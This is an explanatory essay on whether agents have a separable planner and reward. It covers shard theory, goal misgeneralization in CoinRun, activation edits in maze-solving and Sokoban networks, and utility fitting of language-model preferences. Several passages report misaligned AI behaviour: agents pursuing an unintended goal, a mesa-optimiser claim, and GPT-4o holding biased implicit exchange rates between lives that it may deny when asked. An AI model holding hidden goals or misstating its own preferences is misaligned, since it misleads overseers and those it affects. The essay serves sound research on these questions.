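The two views differ more over how to judge what people do. Many people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but would not give the same money to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that people learned to care about children mostly through rewards they got from meeting children face to face. Someone who believes in a biased planner could say that these people care equally about both children but fail to act on it. On the shard view, they may not care equally in the first place.

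### Utility as a local exchange rate

Even a person whose values are shards has to make trade-offs. Turner thinks of utility as a yardstick that an agent uses for such trade-offs in a particular context, rather than a quantity it tries to maximise everywhere. For example, someone deciding between an hour's paid work and an hour with their dog needs some exchange rate between money and time with the dog. That rate might work well for everyday choices but be no guide to whether they should maximise the number of dogs in the universe.

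If Turner is right, an observer could correctly infer a person's rate of exchange from their ordinary decisions and still be wrong to apply it to a new situation. The person would have no rate for that situation until they had to work one out, so the observer could be wrong even if the original decisions were unbiased.

### A new reward in each context

Charlie Steiner, who also writes about AI safety, describes a more formal model called a context agent. A context is a small model of part of the world. It contains a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a rule for inferring the current state from what the agent has done and seen. The reward function comes from outside the context, so the agent can use the same context for several purposes.

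The agent begins in a starting context with a starting reward function, R₀. It finds the policy that earns the most reward within that context and takes the policy's first action, a. If a is a physical movement, the agent makes it, observes the result and returns to the start. Otherwise, the action opens a new context with a new reward function, according to a transition rule T:

T(c, a) = (c′, R′).

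Someone who needs groceries might choose the action "go to the shop". This action becomes the goal in a travel context, where the available actions include "put on shoes". The same thing happens at each level, down to the movement of muscles. Contexts can also lead back to each other. If the shopper's bicycle light fails on the way, they may decide to buy batteries, which takes them back to "go to the shop" with a different reward.

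Within any one context, the planner and reward are separable, because the agent can apply the same search to a different reward function. One could also split the whole agent by calling R₀ the reward and everything else the planner, but the planner would then contain a good deal of what most people would call the shopper's values, as in Aronowitz's example of the woman choosing between meat and dairy. R₀ might only favour having groceries, and the shopper pays for food instead of robbing a neighbour because T opens a context in which the options are shops. Steiner points out that much of the agent's common sense enters this way, through the options it considers.

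The model shows that an agent can plan sensibly without having one reward function that covers everything it cares about, but it is not evidence that people are such agents. Steiner designed it partly to capture how people think about a goal like "doing good", which they break down into concrete tasks as they go.

### Can learned values be inherited?

Critics of shard theory object that people seem to inherit many of their values. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins, found that genetic differences accounted for an average of 49 per cent of the variation between people across human traits. The figure for political values is about 40 per cent. If genes leave most of the cortex close to random, it is not obvious how they could affect someone's politics.

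On AXRP, Pope said he would expect roughly half the variation in almost any behavioural trait to be genetic. He thinks genes do this mainly by adjusting the innate reward circuits. For example, someone whose sugar circuit responds strongly will learn a stronger taste for sweets. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked about religiosity, Pope suggested that genes might affect how rewarding a person finds awe.

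This reply answers the part of the objection that rests on twin studies. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people goes with genetic differences, not how the genes act. Mathematical ability is heritable too, though genes presumably don't encode algebra. But Pope gave no evidence for his suggestion about awe, and we could easily invent a similar story for almost any trait. He also argued that the learning process is robust because blind and sighted people have much the same values despite very different experiences. We would also expect this similarity if genes specified values more directly.

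A rat experiment that Pope described in the same interview is a harder case. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the experimenters then injected them with a compound that mimics the effects of severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although all their experiences of it had been bad.

They cannot have learned to do this from past reward. Pope proposes that one innate circuit learns which things predict a salty taste, and another innate circuit makes those things attractive when the body lacks salt. This may well be correct, but it makes the theory less simple. It also means that the rat's want changes at once while its knowledge of where to find salt stays the same, which is what separability requires.

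### Is the theory precise enough to test?

Nobody has defined a shard precisely enough to find one in a brain. Readers have asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether a neuron can move from one shard to another. On AXRP, Pope declined to say whether a single shard can both propose plans and judge them, because he knew of no evidence either way.

Pope and Turner maintain that shard theory does rule things out, such as people becoming timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, because people have no history of reward that would produce such a shard. A reader replied that one could invent a suitable history, in which sunflowers come to stand for nature and nature for timidity. The prediction is therefore only as reliable as our knowledge of what rewarded a person in the past, and we know very little about that for most adults.

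The theory also has gaps where predictions matter most. Many people would choose $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but $505 in 366 days over $500 in 365 days. Pope and Turner suggest that immediate and distant payments activate different shards, but admit they can't satisfactorily explain why.

Some research on animals fits the idea of competing influences. In Stephan Guyenet's account of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, separate brain regions handle actions such as tracking prey and fleeing predators. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, which lets the strongest one through. But his account doesn't show that reward created the competing influences, and comparing signal strengths sounds rather like the common-currency view of choice.

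Turner responds to the demand for tests by saying that the theory's assumptions can be tested. For instance, if the brain does not learn by reinforcement, the theory fails. But Byrnes makes similar assumptions, so confirming them would not favour shards in particular. Turner has since acknowledged that when he stopped developing the theory, he had not empirically confirmed some of his basic suspicions. Shard theorists had a chance to look for shards directly in a network trained to solve mazes, which the next section covers.

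### Bargaining towards one utility function

Suppose someone gives up an hour with their dog for £10 of extra pay when they are at the office, but pays £30 to free up an hour for the dog when they are at home. They end each day £20 poorer and have no more time with the dog. Using the same exchange rate between money and time in both places would stop the loss. Some critics argue that conflicting shards would therefore bargain until they agreed on one rate for every trade-off, which would give the agent a single utility function.

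The overview *Shard Theory* suggests that shards in large neural networks could be sophisticated enough for researchers to model them as negotiating with each other. It adds that this might explain why people act against their better judgement and why moral reflection changes their values.

Turner partly accepts the argument. He thinks that many agents made of shards, given enough time and the ability to modify themselves, would eventually maximise expected utility, but that they would judge any proposed utility function by their existing values. Someone who loves dogs would reject a function if they saw that maximising it would fill the universe with tiny objects that barely count as dogs. A critic answered that the shards might not be clever enough to foresee such results, and that competition might push an agent to adopt a utility function before it was ready.

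Pope used to believe that shards would make every trade that benefited them all. He told AXRP that he now thinks this would take far too much computation, because the agent would have to predict which contexts it would meet and how much weight each shard should have in them. Even if contexts differed in only 30 yes-or-no features, there would be more than a billion of them.

The amount of computation required is a good reason to doubt that people become fully coherent, but they can still become more coherent. The dog owner can notice the missing £20 without listing a billion contexts. But the loss doesn't determine which exchange rate to adopt, just as the contradiction over bets A and B didn't determine which answer to change. The result depends on which shards have the most influence when the person decides. Even a successful bargain would create a utility function that the person did not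 have before.

### Values built by reflection

Thane Ruthenis accepts much of shard theory but adds a general-purpose planner, which works out what the shards are for and then tries to satisfy them. People can abandon a long-standing way of acting almost overnight because of an argument or a religious conversion, and someone living under a dictatorship can convincingly act out values they don't hold. Shards alone would not allow this if they changed only gradually through reward.

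Someone camping in a forest might tense up at a crunching sound in the dark. On reflection, they realise that this reaction helps them avoid an ambush. With that goal in mind, they can camp away from a noisy waterfall and teach their children to do the same. They might then combine this goal with others, such as escaping fights they can't win, into the broader goal of staying alive. Ruthenis thinks people keep combining goals in this way, moving towards one unified set of values. They can then overrule the original shard, for instance by dismissing their fear in a forest they know has no predators.

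Filan used himself as an example on AXRP. He is a vegan who likes the taste of meat but skips the meat dishes on a menu because of an abstract principle. Pope had expected quicker, simpler influences to guide food choices, and he replied that Filan was unusual. He also suggested that people learn to prefer moral beliefs that apply the same principle consistently.

Turner doubts that shards ever lose control to a general planner. He thinks they develop planning as a tool and continue to direct it. He also expects broad shards, such as one for making people happy, to carry over to new situations without first being combined into a single goal.

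The first steps of Ruthenis's account are convincing, since people often work out the purpose of a reaction and then pursue it by other means. But the examples of the camper and the vegan don't show that the process continues until only one goal is left. If it did, people would end up with something like a planner and a reward. But Ruthenis accepts that there are often several valid ways to turn a shard into a value. The camper could decide the fear is about staying safe, or is a weakness to overcome. Two people with the same shards could therefore reflect carefully and arrive at different rewards.

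### What would favour shards over a biased planner

A reward that can depend on any context could fit any set of shards. To compare shards fairly with a planner and a reward, researchers need to specify in advance which contexts the reward stays the same across and which biases the planner has.

For example, an animal could learn to find the same juice in two rooms. Experimenters would then pair the juice with illness in the first room only. They would also need to check that the animal refuses the juice when offered it in the second room, in case it believes that only the first room's juice is bad. If the animal has one reward function, it should now search less hard for the juice in both rooms, though a bias might make the change larger in one of them. On the shard view, the animal should keep searching for the juice in the second room until it has bad experiences there.

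Ordinary habit could also explain why the animal kept looking, so the experimenters should block its usual route. If the animal then worked out a new route to juice it refuses to drink, it would be planning, and the plan would serve a want tied to that room. A defender of the single-reward theory could attribute this to a special bias in the second room. But if every new room needed its own bias, the theory would no longer predict anything.

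The evidence from rats mostly counts against shard theory. In the salt experiment, and in the devaluation experiments with moderately trained rats, the change in what the rats wanted carried over to a situation in which they had not been retrained. But food and salt are basic needs, and innate circuits may handle them differently. Shard theory would have a better chance of being right about values that people acquire through experience, such as concern for strangers. The theory predicts that if a person came to care more about strangers they meet, their concern for distant strangers would grow much less, even if they knew that distant strangers suffer just as much.

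## Do small trained networks contain a goal that can be changed on its own?

An experimenter can come close to changing one goal in a trained neural network while leaving everything else alone. Nobody can make a person care more about distant strangers and change nothing else about them. A network is a chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a picture of a maze, into an output, such as a move. The experimenter knows the training reward, because a programmer wrote it, and can read every number the network computes along the way (its activations). They can then change one activation without changing the network's wiring, and run the network again on the same maze.

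In the rat experiments, researchers had to assume that a large meal had changed how much the rats valued food. With a network, researchers know exactly which number changed. But the numbers are unlabeled, so they still have to work out whether a given number belongs to the goal, the planner, or the network's information about the maze.

### The training reward and what the network pursues

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which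 an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on.

Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training favoured the coin. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Before that test, no one could tell from its behaviour whether it was pursuing lines or yellow things.

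Small changes to the training levels can change what an agent learns to pursue, even if the reward stays the same. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training levels by the agent's regret, meaning how far its reward falls short of the best possible, also helps. The reward function alone is therefore a poor guide to what a trained network will do in a new place.

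The CoinRun agent's behaviour doesn't show that it has two parts, a set of skills that carried over to the new levels and a goal that went wrong. A single rule, "move right and jump over whatever is in the way", would produce the same behaviour without a stored goal. The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation doesn't exclude this, because it requires only that some reward function explain the agent's path better than a fixed rule does. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it reliably walked to the goal's old location, but only 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The test separates competent from incompetent behaviour well, but it shows only that an agent behaves as if it had a goal.

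### Looking for the goal in the critic

The CoinRun agents are actor-critic systems. The critic predicts reward, so it seems the obvious place to look for the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

The actor pursued something different from what the critic valued. The critic gave its highest values just before the end wall, so an actor that followed the critic would stop there. When the researchers let agents pass through the wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. This can happen because the critic plays no part in choosing moves once training is over.

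A critic also mixes what things are worth with how the world works. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studied an agent trained on Crafter, a survival game, by changing one detail of a scene at a time. The agent's critic had learned when a diamond can be collected and that food and water affect health. A high value for a scene could therefore reflect what the agent would gain there, how easily it could gain it, or both.

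Engineers can build an agent whose planner and reward are separate. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes "successor features", which split a value into a part that depends on how the world changes and a part that depends on the reward. If an agent expects to collect three coins and one key, and its reward is 2 per coin and 5 per key, the value is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. If a programmer sets the reward for keys to 0, the value of the same course of action becomes 6, and the agent doesn't have to relearn where coins and keys are. This works only for rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features, and an ordinary network has no separate list of reward weights to edit.

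### Moving the cheese inside a maze-solver

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, supervised by Turner, the shard theorist, searched for goals inside an ordinary network with 3.5 million parameters. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

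Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a formula based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. One of the three, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped to predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps, though an efficient planner's choice would depend only on the steps. The network seems more likely to go to the cheese when it is close in a straight line, even if the route there is no shorter.

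We would expect this if seeing nearby cheese activated a cheese shard. But a network would show the same pattern if it had one fixed reward for both the cheese and the corner, and a planner that partly misjudged distance by eye. The statistics on the network's choices don't favour either description.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 of these channels, activations were high wherever the cheese was. To see whether these 11 affected the network's moves, the researchers copied the channels' activations from one maze into another. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The effect was much weaker away from the fork. Averaged over all the squares in a maze, move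 probabilities changed by 1.26 per cent when the cheese's position was random and by 0.88 per cent when it was the same.

The researchers then tried to redirect the network. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored these edits by the typical probability of a correct step on the direct route to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11. If the probability were 0.695 at every step, the network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move less than 3 per cent of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour.

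Redirection became less reliable as the target got further from the path between the network's starting point and the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that Mini and colleagues didn't find.

### Did the edit change a want or a belief?

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as part of a goal representation, but the edits may have changed the network's information about where the cheese was without changing its attraction to cheese. Similarly, someone who hears that the bakery has moved will walk to the new address and still want bread.

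Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. They recorded how the layer's activations differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference while the network ran. The network ignored the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved just as it did without cheese. But adding the difference didn't make the network more likely to go for the cheese. If the difference had encoded how strongly the network pursued cheese, we would expect adding it to have some effect.

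One could reply that a maze-solver's goal is just a place to go. A navigation program accepts any destination, and it makes no difference whether we call the address a belief or a want. In that limited sense, the maze network has a goal that an experimenter can partly change on its own. A stronger test would be to make the network use the same path-finding to reach a different kind of target, such as dead ends.

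The network's attraction to the corner might be closer to a want. The researchers changed a maze so that the network could reach a higher point in the top right, and recorded how its activations changed. Adding this change to its activations in the original maze drew the network further into the corner. The researchers suggest this may have raised the priority of going there. But the change came from moving walls, so it might instead encode an open route. Subtracting it didn't make the corner less attractive.

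The study shows that the network represents the location of a goal and that this representation affects its moves. It doesn't show that the network plans, because the researchers did not work out how the network finds its way. Without knowing what the planner is, we can't tell whether an edit to the goal left the planner unchanged.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Networks that play Sokoban provide much better evidence of planning. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of its rules. They process the board several times before each move.

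*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to look for plans in one of these networks. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. The probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction, far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Together, the probes' predictions traced routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

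To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then changed the activations to mark squares on the short route as ones the agent would never enter, and to point the agent towards the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random edits of a similar size. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random edits.

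These edits changed how the agent solved the level, but it still put every box on a target. They are strong evidence that the network plans, but they don't test whether its goal can be changed on its own, because the goal stayed the same.

### Where the Sokoban network keeps its preferences

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network's plans predict its moves about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained much of how that network builds its plans. In 59 of its 96 channels, a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

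The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. If a route runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along it and weaken it. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

Eight further channels mostly mark where the targets are, so the network represents the targets separately from its plans. Researchers can also change the planner without changing the goal. The network learned on 10 × 10 boards and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, because its routes faded out before they connected. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that maintain and extend routes 1.2 times as strong, the network solved such levels up to 25 × 25, still moving the boxes to the targets.

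The network usually chooses short routes because it extends all routes at the same speed and the short ones connect first. The training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for each step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that longer routes have lower activations.

They checked this by giving the network a head start on two routes in one level, a long one of 13 steps and a short one of 7. With two squares missing from each, the network chose the long route. When the long route had three squares missing and the short one two, it chose the short one, so it favoured the route closer to completion.

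A programmer can reduce the weight the first navigation program gives to tolls by changing one number. Nobody has found a number like this for route length in the Sokoban network, and changing its preference for short routes seems to require changing how it plans. We could describe the network as having the goal of finding a short route and a planner that is easy to mislead, or as having the goal of finding any complete route and a planner that usually finishes the short ones first. We know far more about this network's mechanism than about any person's, but that knowledge doesn't determine where to draw the line between planner and reward.

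Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues goals of its own through internal reasoning. They suggest that the path channels act as a value function, because they carry information about success and failure along each route. But these channels also contain the plan. A single activation represents both a possible move and how promising it is, so it is hard to see the plan and its evaluation as separate parts.

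It might still be possible to change which squares the network treats as targets. Routes start at the targets because certain connections respond to the colour of target squares. A researcher could try to make those connections respond to another colour and leave the ones that extend routes untouched. If the network then pushed boxes to the new squares by sensible routes, that would be good evidence that its goal can be changed on its own, at least for where the boxes should go.

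### Looking ahead in chess

A chess network can plan, though no one has found a goal inside it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network behind the program Leela Chess Zero. They found that it represents future moves in tactical puzzles, and that interfering with its activations on the squares of those moves has an unusually large effect on its current move. They tested only one line of play in each puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and reported evidence that it considers several lines.

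These experiments tested whether the network represents future moves, not whether it has a representation of winning that one could replace with another goal, such as losing as fast as possible. It may not have one. The goal in chess is always to win, so the network could have learned which moves are good without representing that goal separately.

Looking ahead is also only one influence on the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors, roughly the network's habits about what to play, can override it. Replacing the goal of the look-ahead might therefore leave some moves unchanged, much as well-trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want.

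### How much small games can tell us

Small games are unusually easy to study. A maze or a Sokoban board is a grid, and the channels of these networks keep its shape, so researchers could sometimes find the cheese or a plan just by looking at the channels. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the Sokoban network's 96 channels or explain why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan. They found similar planning mechanisms in four more networks of the same design, but they caution that other designs may learn something different. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do.

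Results from small networks show that training on reward alone can produce internal plans, and that a network can plan well while one of its preferences exists only in the way it plans. The Sokoban network is therefore evidence against the claim that every capable planner must store all its preferences separately. But these results don't establish how common such arrangements are in larger systems, and they are weak grounds for expecting an edit that works on a maze-solver to work on a much larger network.

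Larger systems may also differ because they have to pursue many kinds of goals. The cheese and the Sokoban targets moved from level to level, so both networks had to track where these objects were. But neither network ever had to seek anything else, so training did not favor a part that could be changed to redirect the network to a different kind of object. Such a part would be more useful in a system that has to pursue whatever its instructions name. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* reports that agents trained on more goals have better implicit representations of the world. This suggests that variety in goals affects what a network learns to represent, although the result concerns knowledge of the world rather than the agents' goals.

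Researchers have begun to look for goals in language models that receive a task in words. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for explicit representations of goals and sub-goals during coding tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a model moving through a grid world encodes a rough map that includes its own position and the position of the goal. The maze network's cheese channels hold the same kind of information. This result doesn't show whether the model has a separate part that determines what it pursues.

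## Do large language models have preferences that fit a utility function?

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions about which of two outcomes it prefers, and check whether the answers fit one ranking. It is harder to know whose preferences the answers express. The maze and Sokoban networks each did one task, but a few lines of text can make a language model answer as a senator, a pirate or a helpful assistant.

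### Which agent has the preferences?

The agent could be the network itself, a very large calculation that predicts how a text continues. It could also be the assistant, the character that developers train the network to produce in conversation, or whatever character a prompt describes. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) describe the network in their experiments as one "player" of many characters.

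Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, show how much a model's stated preferences depend on the character it plays. They had a single network, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, state preferences as various American politicians, then fitted a utility function to the answers it gave as each one. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13.

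*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) gives a reason to expect this variety: networks learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and developers then train them on feedback from many people who may apply different standards. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, some of them researchers at the AI company Anthropic, add that a language model acts as an optimiser only if developers train it to.

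Prompts suggest another way to divide an agent into a planner and a reward. If a network takes in a description of what a character wants and produces what such a character would do, the network works like a planner and the description like a reward function. Changing the description then tests whether the two are separable. But this test doesn't show what the network wants, if anything, when nobody gives it a character. Studies that question a chat model without assigning a character mostly measure the preferences of the trained assistant.

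### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which outcome it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen.

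They then fitted a random-utility model to the answers. In this model, the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices left out of the fitting, a single noisy ranking describes the answers well.

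The fit improved with scale. Models that scored higher on a standard test of general knowledge had firmer preferences, and the largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. The utilities that larger models assigned to gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

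A consistent ranking alone is weak evidence that a model wants anything. Someone with no preferences who always picked the alphabetically first option would also rank options consistently. But that rule would not produce sensible utilities for gambles. Nor would it produce another pattern that Mazeika and colleagues found, in which larger models valued some situations according to their likely outcomes. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

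The most disturbing results concern exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good X:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

If two goods have the same a and their values of b differ by 2.3a, one unit of the good with the higher b is worth ten units of the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The curves implied that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

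### When the wording or the options change

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each gave much the same rankings when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long software logs.

The order of the options did sometimes affect the answer. GPT-4o answered "A" when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and again when the two were swapped. But it chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by answering "A" in both orders when it has to pick. Counting these answers as ties improved the fit across many models, which supports this reading. It also shows that the fitted utilities depend on a decision about which answers express a preference.

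*Utility Engineering* did not let models decline to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether this mattered, using GPT-4o and the same countries. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, the model chose the middle for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale without that option, it again favoured some countries over others.

GPT-4o may value all lives equally and break ties in a regular way when it has to, or it may have learned to give the polite answer whenever it can. A tie-breaking rule would explain a preference between equal numbers of lives, but not a willingness to trade ten lives for one. The neutral answers don't show which explanation is right, because a model trained to avoid offence would give neutral answers regardless of what its other choices implied.

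Wording can also affect a model's choice when there is no neutral answer. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium version of a product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect. These choices may still be consistent, since someone can reasonably want better chocolates for a birthday than for a packed lunch, but a utility function for products then has to include the occasion.

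Language models may have a similar problem when they judge what other people want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether such judgments agree with each other. For example, a person who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent to swapping the first for the second plus $10. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could accurately summarise the models' judgments. An observer who uses a language model to estimate someone's reward function may therefore introduce contradictions that aren't in the person's own preferences.

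### One ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues argue that random noise around one ranking can't explain all contradictory choices, though it can explain some. They tested seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared jokes, the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might kill.

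The test checks a rule that should hold if a model has a single ranking with the same noise for every item. If the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, and their answers were inconsistent even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

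This result is less damaging to Mazeika and colleagues than it looks, because their utility model lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A and B have an average utility of 1, with variances of 4 and 0, and C has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.25. The model then predicts that B beats C about 98 per cent of the time but A beats C only about 69 per cent, which breaks the rule without requiring a second ranking.

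However, Chawla and colleagues also found a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Unequal noise can't explain this, because the outcome with the higher average utility should still be chosen more than half the time.

Several consistent rankings can produce a circle between them. Imagine that a model answers a third of the time from each of these rankings:

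- chocolate, salad, soup
- salad, soup, chocolate
- soup, chocolate, salad

Chocolate then beats salad two times in three, salad beats soup two times in three, and soup beats chocolate two times in three. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of this kind and found that they generally predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, but DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. The DeepSeek figure is rough, because the method allowed at most five rankings and was less reliable at five in tests on artificial data.

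A model that uses several rankings doesn't always have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most. Denver's population is a matter of fact, so this looks like confusion about Denver, as Chawla and colleagues recognise. They suggest that the mixtures reflect different systems of value when the questions are moral, but the statistics would look much the same if the model were confused about those questions too. They also say only that the model chooses as if it had these rankings, and make no claim about the mechanism behind its choices.

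### Do preferred outcomes change what a model does?

A reward function should influence every action that affects the agent's reward, not only its answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven more recent models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

They first repeated the utility fitting with outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, so the central finding of *Utility Engineering* holds for newer models. High accuracy doesn't rule out the circles that Chawla and colleagues found, because a single ranking still gets two of the three choices in a circle right. Some of the choices may also have been easy, since many outcomes specified a number of lives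 saved.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. They compared each model's work for outcomes it ranked high with its work for outcomes it ranked low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which was which. The researchers also varied the prompt in other ways to check that the quality of the work could change.

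| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks highly | Winning funds an outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | Names no funded outcome | 40.5% |

Chance would give 50 per cent. The models could do better work when urged to, but offering them an outcome they had ranked highly did not reliably improve it. They may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may have learned to work equally hard whatever the stakes. The first explanation is less plausible because harmful outcomes made the work worse, although Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

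Other behaviour does seem to depend on who benefits. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that preferences predicted models' advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. So the fitted utilities predict some behaviour beyond answers to a questionnaire, but they don't work as a general incentive. This is closer to values tied to contexts than to one reward function that guides everything the model does.

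Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts try to recover the planner as well as the reward in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). The language models played three games in which self-interest conflicts with the interests of others or the environment. The fitted reward weights the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The planner can discount the future, look only one step ahead, repeat earlier actions or choose at random.

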